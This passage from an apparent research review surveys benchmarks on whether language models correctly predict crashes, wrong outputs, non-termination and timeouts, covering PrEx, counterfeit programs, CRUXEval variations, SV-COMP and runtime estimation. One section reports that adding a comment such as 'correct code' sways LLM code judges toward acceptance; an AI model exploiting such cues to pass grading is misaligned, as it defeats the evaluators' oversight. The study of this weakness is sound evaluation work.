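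A prompt can also leave out information that determines the outcome. This is common in notebooks, documents in which data scientists write and run code one cell at a time. A cell can crash because of a variable that an earlier cell changed, and the variable's current value appears nowhere in the code. *CRANE-LLM* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen models on 111 machine-learning notebooks that contain crashes, asking the models to predict whether the target cell would crash before it ran. Adding information about the notebook's live state to the code raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, so some of the mistakes were due to missing information. The gain was larger when the models also had to diagnose the cause. According to *JunoBench* (2025), which supplied the notebooks, the models' F1 scores in that study were between 57.7% and 64.6%. It is not clear from the accuracy and F1 figures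 whether the remaining mistakes were mostly missed crashes.

### Programs that come with their own rules

Marinov and colleagues designed a test, Program Executability Prediction (PrEx), that gives the model all the information it needs to predict the outcome. The programs are written in a small C-like language with no files, network or user input. Each prompt contains the language's grammar, a numbered list of formal rules and one program. Under a typical rule, division by zero causes an error and stops the program. The model must answer whether the program succeeds or ends in an error and, if it answers that there is an error, cite the rule that produces it.

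The researchers made five broken copies of each of 491 valid programs, for a total of 2,455. Each copy has one of five faults: a division by zero, a modulo by zero (taking the remainder after dividing by zero), an undeclared variable, or a `break` or `continue` outside a loop. `break` leaves a loop and `continue` skips to its next round, so neither makes sense outside one. In one example, a valid program finds a square root by counting upwards in a loop. The broken copy has an extra line that sets a variable to zero inside the loop, and then divides by that variable.

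People wrote 162 of the programs (median length 19 lines). A language model translated another 165 from C++ (median 106 lines). A fuzzer, which is a tool that generates random code, produced the other 164 (median 786 lines).

Marinov and colleagues changed the meanings of the symbols to test whether models apply the rules they are given or rely on the symbols' usual meanings. In the swapped condition, plus means minus, and the signs for multiplication and division trade places. In the replaced condition, unfamiliar characters such as stars and triangles stand for the operators and keywords. The rules in the prompt define the new meanings. The researchers wrote these rules in two styles, one that breaks a calculation into the smallest possible steps and a coarser one called the K-framework. Combining the two styles with the three sets of symbols (original, swapped and replaced) gives six configurations.

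The table shows accuracy under the K-framework for the three strongest models. Ministral and Qwen2.5-Coder answered both directly and after writing out their reasoning. DeepSeek-Qwen always writes out its reasoning.

| Model | Human-written: ordinary / swapped / replaced | Fuzzer: ordinary / swapped / replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, direct | 90 / 75 / 32% | 65 / 37 / 24% |
| Ministral 3 14B, with reasoning | 99 / 79 / 91% | 88 / 54 / 66% |
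| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct | 70 / 57 / 39% | 51 / 26 / 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with reasoning | 99 / 81 / 72% | 73 / 48 / 24% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 / 77 / 98% | 89 / 58 / 68% |

On short programs with ordinary symbols, all three models were almost perfect when they reasoned in writing. Written reasoning also raised Ministral's accuracy from 32% to 91% when the symbols were new. But it didn't improve the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on long programs with replaced symbols, and it lowered that of the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 3B from 44% to 32% on ordinary human-written programs.

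These accuracies understate how often the models foresee an error, because an answer counts as correct only if it cites the right rule. Qwen2.5-Coder, for example, predicted an error in a five-line program with a stray `continue`, but cited the rule for `break`. DeepSeek-Qwen correctly explained that another program takes the remainder of a division by zero, but gave the number of the neighboring rule. A model that always predicted success would score 17%, about the same as random answers, so a very low accuracy doesn't show whether a model always predicts success or is guessing.

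### From counts to rates

Marinov and colleagues also sorted these three models' mistakes by type and concluded that false success is very common. DeepSeek-Qwen, for instance, made 822 mistakes on the translated programs, and 695 of them were false successes. But there were five broken programs for every valid one, so the counts alone exaggerate the models' bias toward predicting success.

The paper gives no rates, so the percentages below are published counts divided by the following totals. The researchers report 5,832 cases for the human-written group, which is 162 programs in six versions (one valid and five broken) under six configurations. The same calculation gives 990 valid and 4,950 broken cases for the translated group, and 984 valid and 4,920 broken cases for the fuzzer group.

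| Programs | Model | False-success rate | False-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 549 of 4,860 (11%) | roughly 60 of 972 at most (6%) |
| Translated | DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 695 of 4,950 (14%) | at most 127 of 990 (13%) |
| Fuzzer-generated | All three, lowest and highest | 372 to 1,484 of 4,920 (8% to 30%) | 341 to 453 of 984 (35% to 46%) |

For the translated programs, the 127 is the 822 mistakes minus the false successes. It includes wrong rules and unusable answers, so the real false-error rate is probably lower than 13%. The 60 for human-written programs is an estimate. DeepSeek-Qwen's average accuracy on those programs implies about 670 mistakes, of which 549 were false successes and at least 63 were wrong rules, leaving at most about 60.

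In both groups, DeepSeek-Qwen seems more likely to miss a real failure than to predict one that doesn't happen. On the translated programs, false successes outnumber false errors by at least five to one, but the imbalance is far smaller than those counts suggest, and the rates of the two errors may be nearly equal.

Most of these false successes also come from the changed symbols. With ordinary symbols, DeepSeek-Qwen got 98% of the translated programs right under one style of rules and 97% under the other. That is about 50 mistakes of any kind, so its false-success rate on ordinary code was about 3% at most. The other 645 or so false successes occurred where symbols had new meanings, a rate of about 20%.

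The swapped condition makes false predictions of success likely even if a model has no bias toward expecting programs to work. Multiplication and division trade signs, so a division of 3,045 by zero appears as `3045 * 0`. A model that reads the star in the usual way sees a harmless multiplication and predicts success. The opposite mistake, reading a multiplication by zero as a division, would produce a false error. It should be rarer because valid programs have little reason to multiply by zero, while the researchers put a division by zero into every sixth program. Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy on division by zero dropped when they swapped the symbols. Overlooking every disguised division would lower accuracy by 17 percentage points, which is most of the 18 to 27 points that the three models lost on human-written programs.

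On the fuzzer-generated programs, the direction reverses. All three models wrongly predicted errors for valid programs at a higher rate than they wrongly predicted success for broken ones. The highest false-success rate was 30%, and the lowest false-error rate was 35%. Judged by counts alone, one model would look strongly optimistic, because it made 1,484 false successes while no model made more than 453 false errors. Unusable answers, which were more frequent in this group, are excluded from both rates and could narrow the gap. The gap could also be wider than measured, because the researchers labeled a program as broken if they had inserted a fault in it. If the program never reached the faulty line, "success" would have been the right answer but would still have counted as a mistake.

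The length of these programs may explain the false errors. On Hora's complex tests, false errors also rose, along with false successes. Another possible explanation is that random code, unlike the code in the other groups, has no purpose. A model that recognizes a square-root program can guess that it was written to work, but a fuzzer's output gives no basis for that guess. Results on long programs that do have a purpose could help separate the two explanations, but the longest translated program has 597 lines, fewer than the typical fuzzer program, and Marinov and colleagues don't break down the mistakes by length within a group.

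## Tests with code that looks correct and is not

Researchers can use buggy programs to test whether models predict what a program is meant to do instead of tracing its code. If a model's wrong answer is exactly what a correct version would have returned, the model probably relied on the program's purpose. When a model fails to predict a crash, its answer usually doesn't show whether it did this.

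### Counterfeit programs

In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, an early test of this kind, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) had three models that are now old, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder, write many solutions to programming problems. They kept the wrong solutions that passed a weak check and called them counterfeits. On HumanEval, a set of simple Python exercises, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of a large set of tests. On interview problems from the website LeetCode, it had to finish in time without crashing and give a wrong answer. On ODEX, whose exercises use Python libraries, it only had to be valid Python and under 500 characters.

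The researchers then set three tasks. In the first, a model read a problem description and a program and judged whether the program was correct. Half of the programs were counterfeits. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 were right about 60% of the time and did much better on correct programs than on counterfeits, so they must have accepted between about 40% and 80% of the counterfeits. GPT-4 was right about 80% of the time and wasn't biased toward answering "correct", so it must have accepted at most about 20% of them.

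In the repair task, Gu and colleagues told the model that a program was wrong and asked it to fix the program without showing it which test had failed. They compared its success rate with that of writing a new solution from scratch. Repair did better on only 5 of 46 LeetCode problems for DeepSeek-Coder, and on 14 of 82 HumanEval problems for CodeLlama. The models often couldn't find a fault even when told there was one, so a reluctance to answer "incorrect" can't fully explain why they accepted counterfeits.

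Only the third task, execution prediction, tests whether models predict what code is meant to do instead of what it does. The models saw a program and an input, but not the problem description, and predicted the output. They did well on inputs for which a counterfeit still gives the right output. On inputs for which it gives the wrong output, every model except GPT-4 frequently predicted a correct program's output, sometimes more often than the real one. GPT-4 made this mistake less often. The prompt included an instruction to follow the code even if the function was incorrect, and for HumanEval the open-weight models also saw a worked example in which a function called `add_one` adds two.

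Some of these matches are accidental, because the test included functions that return only `True` or `False`. Any wrong prediction for such a function is automatically the correct program's output.

### One example, line by line

The function `correct_bracketing` should return `True` if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. The counterfeit version begins with a mistaken shortcut. The table shows what this version does when the input is `()`, and what it would do without its first two lines.

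| Line | Code | With the input `()` | Without lines 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `if ")" in brackets:` | The input contains a closing bracket, so the condition is true. | |
| 2 | `return False` | The function returns `False` and ends. | |
| 3 | `open_brackets = 0` | Not reached | The count starts at 0. |
| 4 | `for bracket in brackets:` | Not reached | The loop takes one character at a time. |
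| 5–6 | `if bracket == "(":` then add 1 | Not reached | The first character raises the count to 1. |
| 7–8 | `else:` subtract 1 | Not reached | The second character lowers it to 0. |
| 9–10 | `if open_brackets < 0:` return `False` | Not reached | The count never falls below 0. |
| 11 | `return open_brackets == 0` | Not reached | The function returns `True`. |

GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning step by step. At line 1, it identified the closing bracket but concluded that the function wouldn't return `False` because the bracket came after an opening one. Bracket order matters to the function's purpose, but line 1 doesn't check it, and GPT-4 treated the line as if it did.

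In another of the paper's examples, the call `sort_even([1, 2, 3])` returns `[1, 2]` because the code stops when the shorter of two lists runs out. GPT-4 explained this correctly but then answered `[1, 2, 3]`, which a correct program would return. Gu and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so they don't show how common the mistake is.

### Reasoning models mostly follow the code

In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, including in models trained to reason at length before answering. They started with 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, and made one small change to each, for instance turning `<` into `<=` or 1 into 0. The changed program had to run without error and return something different from the original. They did the same to 100 programs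 randomly generated from a small set of list operations. These programs have no recognizable purpose and use names like `f1` and `a2`.

The table shows how often each model predicted the changed program's real output, and how often it gave the original program's output instead. The second rate excludes programs that return `True` or `False`, which avoids the accidental matches in the earlier test.

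| Model | Common functions: real output | Common functions: original's output | Random programs: real output | Random programs: original's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 73.4% | 26.1% | 87.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 16.0% | 93.5% | 0.2% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 95.7% | 3.0% | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98.2% | 0.6% | 98.9% | 0% |
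| o3-mini (reasoning) | 99.9% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

For the three older models, this is good evidence that familiarity with a function outweighs its actual code in their predictions. Most of DeepSeek-Coder's mistakes on the common functions matched the original code's output, but few of its many mistakes on the random programs did. All three models also predicted random code more accurately than a familiar function with one symbol changed. That comparison is rough because the two sets differ in other ways, but the result is hard to explain if the models were simply bad at tracing code.

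The effect is almost absent in the reasoning models. It didn't return with longer programs either, though the tests covered only a short range of lengths. DeepSeek-Coder, by contrast, gave the original program's output 77% of the time for programs of around 15 lines.

Reasoning models still recognize what code is for. In *Seeking Specifications* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 inferred the program's intended function in all but three of almost 600 attempts, which included programs with injected bugs or anonymous function names. All three failures were on programs with both. DeepSeek-R1 can therefore usually tell what a buggy program should do, but in the test by Yang and colleagues it almost never gave the intended behavior as its prediction. The studies used different programs and instructions, but together they suggest that recognizing the purpose does little harm if the model goes on to trace the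 code.

### Misleading names do less damage than confusing ones

If models rely on purpose reading, misleading names should also cause mistakes. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Names Disappear* by renaming everything in working programs and asking four models for the output. The new names were neutral labels such as `var1`, confusing long strings of nearly identical characters, or misleading names such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. These are the accuracies on 96 competitive-programming solutions.

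| Model | Original names | Neutral | Confusing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 75.5% |

Misleading names lowered scores by at most 5.5 percentage points, while confusing names lowered them by 7.5 to 24. If the models had been inferring the code's purpose from the names, misleading names should have lowered scores the most. The larger drops look more like trouble keeping track of which variable is which. Results were mixed on a second set of 37 longer programs, where misleading names lowered Qwen3-Coder's score the most, from 92.6% to 83.7%.

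This is evidence against the simple version of the explanation, in which the model guesses from the function's name. It is only weak evidence against the version in which the model recognizes the algorithm, because renaming doesn't change the code's structure. The original names in competitive programs are also mostly one or two letters long, so they gave little indication of the code's purpose even before renaming.

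Le and colleagues found signs of another shortcut, recalling answers from training. They gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. Llama 4 Maverick did this for nine competitive-programming samples with the original names, five with confusing names and three with misleading ones. The original names seem to have helped it recall the old answers.

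### What happens to a 99% score when the question changes

Recall may also explain part of the April 2026 results from Spiess and colleagues, whose exception test appeared in the previous section. They also varied the CRUXEval questions whose code runs normally by changing the inputs, rewriting the code without changing what it does (for example, turning `for` loops into `while` loops or adding lines that have no effect), and replacing the variable names with irrelevant ones from popular Python projects.

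| Accuracy on | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.8% |
| New inputs | 79.6% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Rewritten code | 76.4% | 95.8% | 87.9% |
| Renamed variables | 75.8% | 98.4% | 93.9% |
| Programs with every input right | 56.1% | 97.2% | 82.8% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini are indistinguishable on the published benchmark but about 20 points apart on most of the variations. The last row counts a program only if the model predicts its output correctly for every input, which GPT-5.2 did for little more than half of the programs.

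When Spiess and colleagues added instructions about types and exceptions to the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 76.2% on the original questions, but only from 79.6% to 76.0% on the new inputs. Changing any one of the input, the code, the names or the instructions leaves its accuracy between 75% and 80%. One would expect this if GPT-5.2 had memorized the answers to the published questions and could retrieve them only when the whole prompt resembled its training data. The researchers suggest a different explanation, that the smaller GPT-5 Nano may be less prone to overfitting, but the two are compatible. They used default settings and a prompt that forbade extra output, so GPT-5.2 might do better if allowed to write out its reasoning.

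CRUXEval's functions are short and artificial, so they rarely have much purpose to infer. GPT-5.2's losses are therefore little evidence about whether it relies on a function's apparent purpose, but they suggest a related way of missing crashes. Every original question has an ordinary value as its answer, so a model that recalls that answer when a new input makes the function crash will wrongly predict success.

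Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions along each run's path through the code, such as each round of a loop and each condition inside it. Average accuracy across 14 models, most of them small, fell from 59% for runs with at most one decision to 34% for runs with more than 27. Gemini, however, did slightly better on runs with more decisions. Long runs come from different programs than short ones, so the number of decisions may not be the only cause of the fall.

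### Code judges and the comment "correct code"

People also use language models to grade code without running it. Moon, Hwang and colleagues tested whether superficial features change the grade in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025). For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginners' contest problems, with one correct and one wrong human solution per problem, and removed all comments from the solutions. Then they added features that don't affect what the code does, such as the comment "correct code" or a set of comments describing the wrong task.

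The table shows error rates for Python. The first number in each cell is the share of wrong programs that the judge accepted, and the second is the share of correct programs that it rejected.

| Judge | No comments | "Correct code" | Wrong task described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% / 15% | 49% / 8% | 18% / 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% / 20% | 48% / 12% | 24% / 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% / 36% | 35% / 17% | 15% / 51% |
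| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% / 51% | 42% / 17% | 7% / 76% |

When programs had no comments, GPT-4o and Gemini leaned toward accepting them, while Claude and Llama leaned toward rejecting them. If language models generally assumed that code works, all four should have leaned toward accepting.

The comment "correct code" made every judge more likely to accept programs but barely changed how well it told correct programs from incorrect ones. For GPT-4o, *d′* went from about 1.36 to 1.44, while *c* doubled from about 0.34 to 0.70. Llama's *c* went from −0.50 to +0.38, a change from leaning toward rejection to leaning toward acceptance. Comments describing the wrong task made the judges more likely to reject programs, and Llama rejected three quarters of the correct ones. These judges relied on a program's stated purpose instead of its behavior, but whether that made them optimistic depended on what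 the comment claimed.

The effects of other features are harder to explain as hints about the code's purpose. Replacing each variable name with 24 random letters should remove such hints, yet it led GPT-4o to accept 45% of wrong programs and Claude to accept 31%. Adding eight unused functions raised the share Gemini accepted from 37% to 53%. Moon and colleagues suspect that the models mistake length for sophistication.

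They also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. It then accepted 30% of the wrong programs instead of 37%, but rejected 36% of the correct ones instead of 20%, so it was stricter but no more accurate. Adding the comment "correct code" still raised its acceptance of wrong programs from 30% to 37%. None of the six judges in the study was a reasoning model, so it is unclear whether the comment would sway one that traces code as carefully as o3-mini.

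### From wrong outputs to crashes

Most of this evidence comes from programs that finish. Gu and colleagues excluded crashes and timeouts from their LeetCode set, Yang and colleagues discarded any changed program that raised an error, and Moon and colleagues chose only solutions that had failed by giving a wrong answer. A model that predicts the intended output for such a program has wrongly predicted success only if success requires the right result as well as a clean exit.

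Accepting a bad program similarly differs from predicting a clean run. A judge can miss a wrong formula and still be right that the program will run, or reject a program while expecting it to run without error. But the two mistakes sometimes coincide. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, a counterfeit called `reverse_delete` should remove certain letters from a word and check whether the rest reads the same backwards. Its description gives the example of removing "a" and "e" from "abcde". The loop is set to visit five positions because the word initially has five letters. By the fifth position, only "bcd" is left, so asking for a fifth letter raises an exception.

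The judging model identified that the function changes the word while looping over it, but accepted the program on the grounds that each removal creates a new string. That new string causes a crash on the first example in the program's description, because it is shorter than the loop requires. The model had found the line with the problem but wrongly dismissed it, much as GPT-4 did with the closing bracket.

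## Tests of whether a program will finish in time

A run can also fail because something stops it before it finishes. The program may never end, or it may need more time than the limit allows. For example, a loop that counts to a trillion at 50 million iterations a second takes about five and a half hours, so it fails under a ten-minute limit but succeeds under a one-day limit. A command can also wait for typed input, in which case whether it finishes depends on someone outside the program.

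Watching a program run can't show that it will never end, because a program still running after ten minutes may finish in the eleventh. *CWM* (2025) introduced Meta's Code World Model, a language model trained partly on records of running programs. In the paper's termination test, a model could name an input for which a program supposedly runs forever. The test accepted a timeout as confirmation, so it could mistake a slow program for one that never ends.

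### A loop that ends for every input but one

Reading the code can sometimes settle what watching cannot. In this Python loop, `n` starts as any whole number.

```
while n < 100:
    n = 2 * n * n
```

| Starting value | Value after each round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | | The loop never starts. |
| 3 | 18, 648 | Ends after two rounds |
| −4 | 32, 2048 | Ends after two rounds |
| 1 | 2, 8, 128 | Ends after three rounds |
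| 0 | 0, 0, 0, … | Never ends |

Every starting value except zero ends the loop within three rounds, because the first round gives at least 2, the second at least 8 and the third at least 128. Zero stays zero and nothing else in the program changes, so the loop never ends. Someone who tried a few thousand random starting values could easily miss zero and conclude that the loop always ends.

No procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Alan Turing proved this result, called the undecidability of the halting problem, in the 1930s. Suppose such a procedure existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist. Many particular programs are still easy to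 decide, including the loop above, but some short ones remain unsolved. For example, nobody knows whether a loop that halves even numbers and replaces each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1 reaches 1 from every positive whole number.

### Language models in a contest for verifiers

SV-COMP is a yearly competition for program verifiers, which are tools that try to prove facts about programs. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, January 2026) tested five language models on the 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025's termination category. The models had to judge whether each program ends for all possible inputs, so the loop above counts as non-terminating. About 66% of the programs always end, and the other 34%, or about 801, can run forever.

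A model could also answer "unknown". If it answered that a program can run forever, it had to supply a proof. The scoring rule, which Beyer and Strejček (2025) set out as chairs of the competition, works like this in the termination category:

| Answer | Program always ends | Program can run forever |
|---|---|---|
| "Always ends" | +2 | −32 |
| "Can run forever" | −16 | +1 with a valid proof, 0 without |
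| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

The scoring penalizes a wrong claim of termination twice as heavily as a wrong claim of non-termination. Sultan and colleagues justify this by arguing that a missed infinite loop can end up in working software, while a false alarm only causes needless caution.

The rule is less lopsided than it looks, though. Let *p* be the chance that the program can run forever, and *v* the chance that the model's proof is valid if it can. The average scores for the two definite answers are

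$$E_{\text{ends}} = 2(1-p) - 32p, \qquad E_{\text{forever}} = vp - 16(1-p)$$

If *p* is the probability that the program can run forever, "always ends" has a higher expected score than "unknown" only when *p* is below 1/17, or about 6%. "Can run forever" has a higher expected score than "unknown" only when *p* is above 16/(16 + *v*), where *v* is the probability that the model's proof is valid. That threshold is about 94% for a model whose proofs are always valid. Both answers then require about 94% certainty, because a claim of termination earns double the reward if correct as well as double the penalty if wrong. The heavier penalty matters more to a model that never answers "unknown", which should answer "can run forever" once *p* passes about 36%.

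The table shows the final scores, out of a maximum of 4,079. In the second column, a verdict counts only if ten answers from the same model agree. Otherwise, it becomes "unknown".

| Model or tool | One answer | Ten answers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| PROTON (verifier, first in 2025) | 3,685 | |
| UAutomizer (verifier, second) | 3,334 | |
| AProVE (verifier, third) | 2,219 | |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
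| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | −5,145 | 546 |

GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third, but only with ten answers per program. Requiring those answers to agree helped mainly by avoiding penalties. With this requirement, Qwen's share of "unknown" answers rose from 2% to 23%. Its F1 for programs that can run forever fell from 78% to 59% when unknowns were counted as mistakes.

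Small differences in score don't mean much, because the four subcategories count equally even though one has 34 programs and another about 1,820. One wrong claim of termination lowers the score by about 548 points in the smallest subcategory and about 10 in the largest. The gap between the better of GPT-5's scores and PROTON's score is 165 points, less than the effect of one such error in the smallest subcategory.

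### Errors in each direction

Here a false success is the answer "always ends" for a program that can run forever. Sultan and colleagues don't report how often each model made each kind of error, but their figures on proofs allow an estimate. GPT-5 gave a valid proof for 40.7% of all the programs that can run forever, and for 41.4% of the ones it correctly identified, so it must have identified 98% of those programs (40.7/41.4). A similar calculation gives the rate of false alarms.

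| Model | False-success rate | False-error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | at most 2% | about 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at most 2% | about 3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22% to 28% | about 4% |

The ranges allow for unknown answers. For CWM and GPT-4o, the same calculation is inconsistent with the paper's F1 scores, so it gives no usable rates.

GPT-5 and Claude do not lean toward predicting that programs terminate. Qwen clearly does, with a *c* of about 0.6 if its "unknown" answers count as missed failures. The share of non-terminating programs would justify a *c* of only about 0.27. Qwen leaned this way even though the prompt warned that wrongly claiming termination would lose the most points. Without that warning, all three models might have missed more infinite loops.

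Long programs caused more trouble. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly judged to end averaged about 13,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Those it judged correctly, with a valid proof where one was needed, averaged fewer than 5,000. GPT-5 failed 15% of the time on programs that run several threads at once, mostly through false alarms, but made almost no mistakes on simple loops and recursion.

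The programs and their correct verdicts are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Sultan and colleagues think memorization is unlikely to explain the results. Their best evidence is that renaming functions and variables didn't lower scores on a related set of termination problems. They also point out that scores fall as programs get longer, but this is weaker evidence, since a model might remember short programs better.

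### Right answers with invalid proofs

The required proof, called a witness, is a graph of program states and the steps between them. It must contain a cycle that the program can follow forever. Sultan and colleagues checked the graphs with UAutomizer. Only 41% of GPT-5's and Claude's correct claims that a program can run forever came with a valid graph, and only 25% of Qwen's did.

In one failure, CWM identified exactly which inputs make a loop run forever but still got the graph wrong. The loop continues while `i` is negative and adds 1 to `i` each round unless `i` is −5, so any run that starts at or below −5 gets stuck at −5. The cycle in CWM's graph went through the line that adds 1. A valid cycle has to skip that line, because a run that keeps adding 1 eventually leaves the loop.

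The graph format causes part of the difficulty. On 40 short programs that can run forever, Claude produced a valid graph in 80% of attempts. When Sultan and colleagues instead asked for a formula describing every input that makes the program run forever, it was right in 87%. On 40 programs with conditions involving squares or products, its success rate with formulas fell to 77%, often because the formula covered only some of those inputs. The low share of valid graphs on the full set therefore doesn't mean most of the correct verdicts were guesses. The competition would probably have accepted a few more graphs too, because it counts a proof if any one of several validators confirms it.

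### How long a run will take

For a program that does end, predicting a timeout means estimating its running time, and the code often doesn't contain enough information for that. Suppose a script compares every pair of records in a file, on a machine that makes 10 million comparisons a second, with a limit of 60 seconds. With 10,000 records it needs about 50 million comparisons and finishes in 5 seconds. With 100,000 records it needs 500 seconds and times out. A machine ten times as fast would finish the larger file in 50 seconds. If the script also sent 1,000 requests to a server, one after another, at 20 milliseconds each, they would add 20 seconds and the run would time out. The result depends on the size of the file, the speed of the machine and the server's response time, and the code may not show any of these.

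Long computations are also hard to simulate in text. *SURGE* (2025) tested how well models predict the output of programs and found that accuracy fell as the real running time grew. On computations that took more than a second, even the strongest models of the time got almost nothing right. To judge whether such a program meets a limit, a model would have to estimate the number of steps instead of following each one.

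Bogomolov and Zharov (2026), in *Towards Evaluation of Implicit Software World Models in Coding LLMs*, asked 12 models to predict the running time of real tests from Python projects. The models saw the library code that each test executes and the test itself. For each model, the researchers fitted a line between real and predicted times on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log_{10}(\text{predicted}) = a\,\log_{10}(\text{actual}) + b$$

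A perfect forecaster would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. All 12 had an *a* below 1, which means they pulled their predictions toward the middle. The last two columns below show the fitted lines' values for a very short run and a long one, assuming the lines hold at both lengths.

| Model | *a* | Typical error | Prediction for 10 milliseconds | Prediction for 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.80 | 3.8-fold | 20 milliseconds | 32 seconds |
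| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 4.9-fold | 35 milliseconds | 134 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.78 | 15-fold | 100 milliseconds | 131 seconds |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.31 | 20-fold | 43 milliseconds | 0.7 seconds |

Bogomolov and Zharov found that most models overestimate running time, but a model that overestimates short runs can still show happy-path bias on timeouts, because timeouts depend on the long runs. With a 60-second limit, GPT-5.4 and Qwen would on average wrongly predict that the 100-second run finishes in time, although both overestimate the short one. Not knowing the machine can't fully explain this, because a slower or faster machine would multiply all the times by roughly the same factor, which would change *b* but not *a*.

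Bogomolov and Zharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 supervise the runs in these experiments. It kept predicting about 20 minutes, whether a run took 7 minutes or 2 hours. This is only an anecdote, but under a one-hour limit, the same estimate would wrongly imply that every two-hour run would finish in time.

Overestimating the time doesn't lead a model to overpredict failure either. The same 12 models also predicted whether each test would pass, and they leaned strongly toward success. GPT-5.5 missed 26.5% of the failing tests, while 98.7% of its predictions of failure were right. For every 100 failing tests, it made about 26 wrong predictions of success and one wrong prediction of failure. GPT-5.4 missed 76.5% of the failing tests and Opus 4.7 missed 65.5%. The tests came from runs before and after a bug fix, so the imbalance probably doesn't come from a large majority of failing runs. As in Hora's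 test, though, predicting failure took more work, since the model also had to name the exception and the line.

A few real measurements can turn a model's underestimates of running time into overestimates. *How Long Will My Language Model Run?* (2026) tested predictions of running time for language-model jobs, including eight configurations of a small model called T5-small. Without examples, a Qwen model underestimated the T5-small times by 98% on average and GPT-OSS by 89%. With five examples, they overestimated by 59% and 53%. A Claude model was within a factor of two every time, with an average error of 15% without examples and 11% with them. The best conventional statistical model, fitted to earlier measurements, had an error of 4%. Eight configurations are too few to rank the methods, but the reversal suggests that Qwen and GPT-OSS underestimated at first partly because they lacked information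 about how long such jobs take.

### Timeouts hidden among other failures

Programming contests run every submission under a time limit, so tests built from these submissions contain real timeouts. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models classify 1,860 programs, with a limit of two seconds per test case. In the hardest version, models chose from nine possible answers, four of which involved exceeding the limit. GPT-4o chose correctly 31% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 26%. These scores combine all nine answers, so they don't show whether a model overlooks timeouts or predicts far too many.

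In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) also let the model give "time limit exceeded" as a verdict, but scored only whether it accepted or rejected the program. A program can have several faults, and a contest's official verdict depends on the first test that fails. The model could also run code, so the results don't measure prediction alone.

Deng and colleagues tested training that penalizes false acceptance more heavily, much as SV-COMP's scoring does. On 630 programs written for 21 hard problems, the published precision and recall imply that the share of bad programs the judge accepted fell from 11% to 7%, while the share of good programs it rejected rose from 23% to 37%. The penalty made the judge stricter but no better at telling good programs from bad ones.

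No published study appears to report separate error rates for runs that time out and runs that finish, with the time limit and hardware specified. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute, because timeouts are so rare in the developers' logs from *RECEIPT* that a model could be right more than 99.8% of the time by always answering "finishes in time".

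## Tests of models that simulate a terminal, a tool or another environment

An agent in training needs something to act on, such as a terminal, a database or a company's booking system, and real ones are expensive to build and keep stable. Some developers therefore replace them with a language world model, a language model that predicts how an environment responds to an action. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which presents Alibaba's model of this kind, writes the task as

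$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f(c,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t})$$

Here *c* describes the environment, *o* is its responses so far, and *a* is the agent's actions, including the new one. The output *ô* is the text the environment should return next.

A command's outcome often depends on events much earlier in the history. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes `report.txt`. The deletion may print nothing informative, but if the agent runs `cat report.txt` many turns later, it should get a missing-file error. A simulator with a happy-path bias would print the file's old contents, and an agent trained on it could learn that deleted files remain readable.

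### GlobeBench

In *GLOBEBENCH*, Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models as environment simulators. They work at Patronus AI, which also entered its own simulator, the Digital World Model. Each of the 1,632 items has a history and one final action, which the researchers ran in fixed software to get the correct response. The items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue. Each tests one of 19 skills, such as enforcing a quota or keeping a written value unchanged.

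An automatic comparison grades the clear cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra grades the rest without being shown which model wrote the answer. A prediction passes only if the whole response is right, so a single wrong number in a long list makes it fail.

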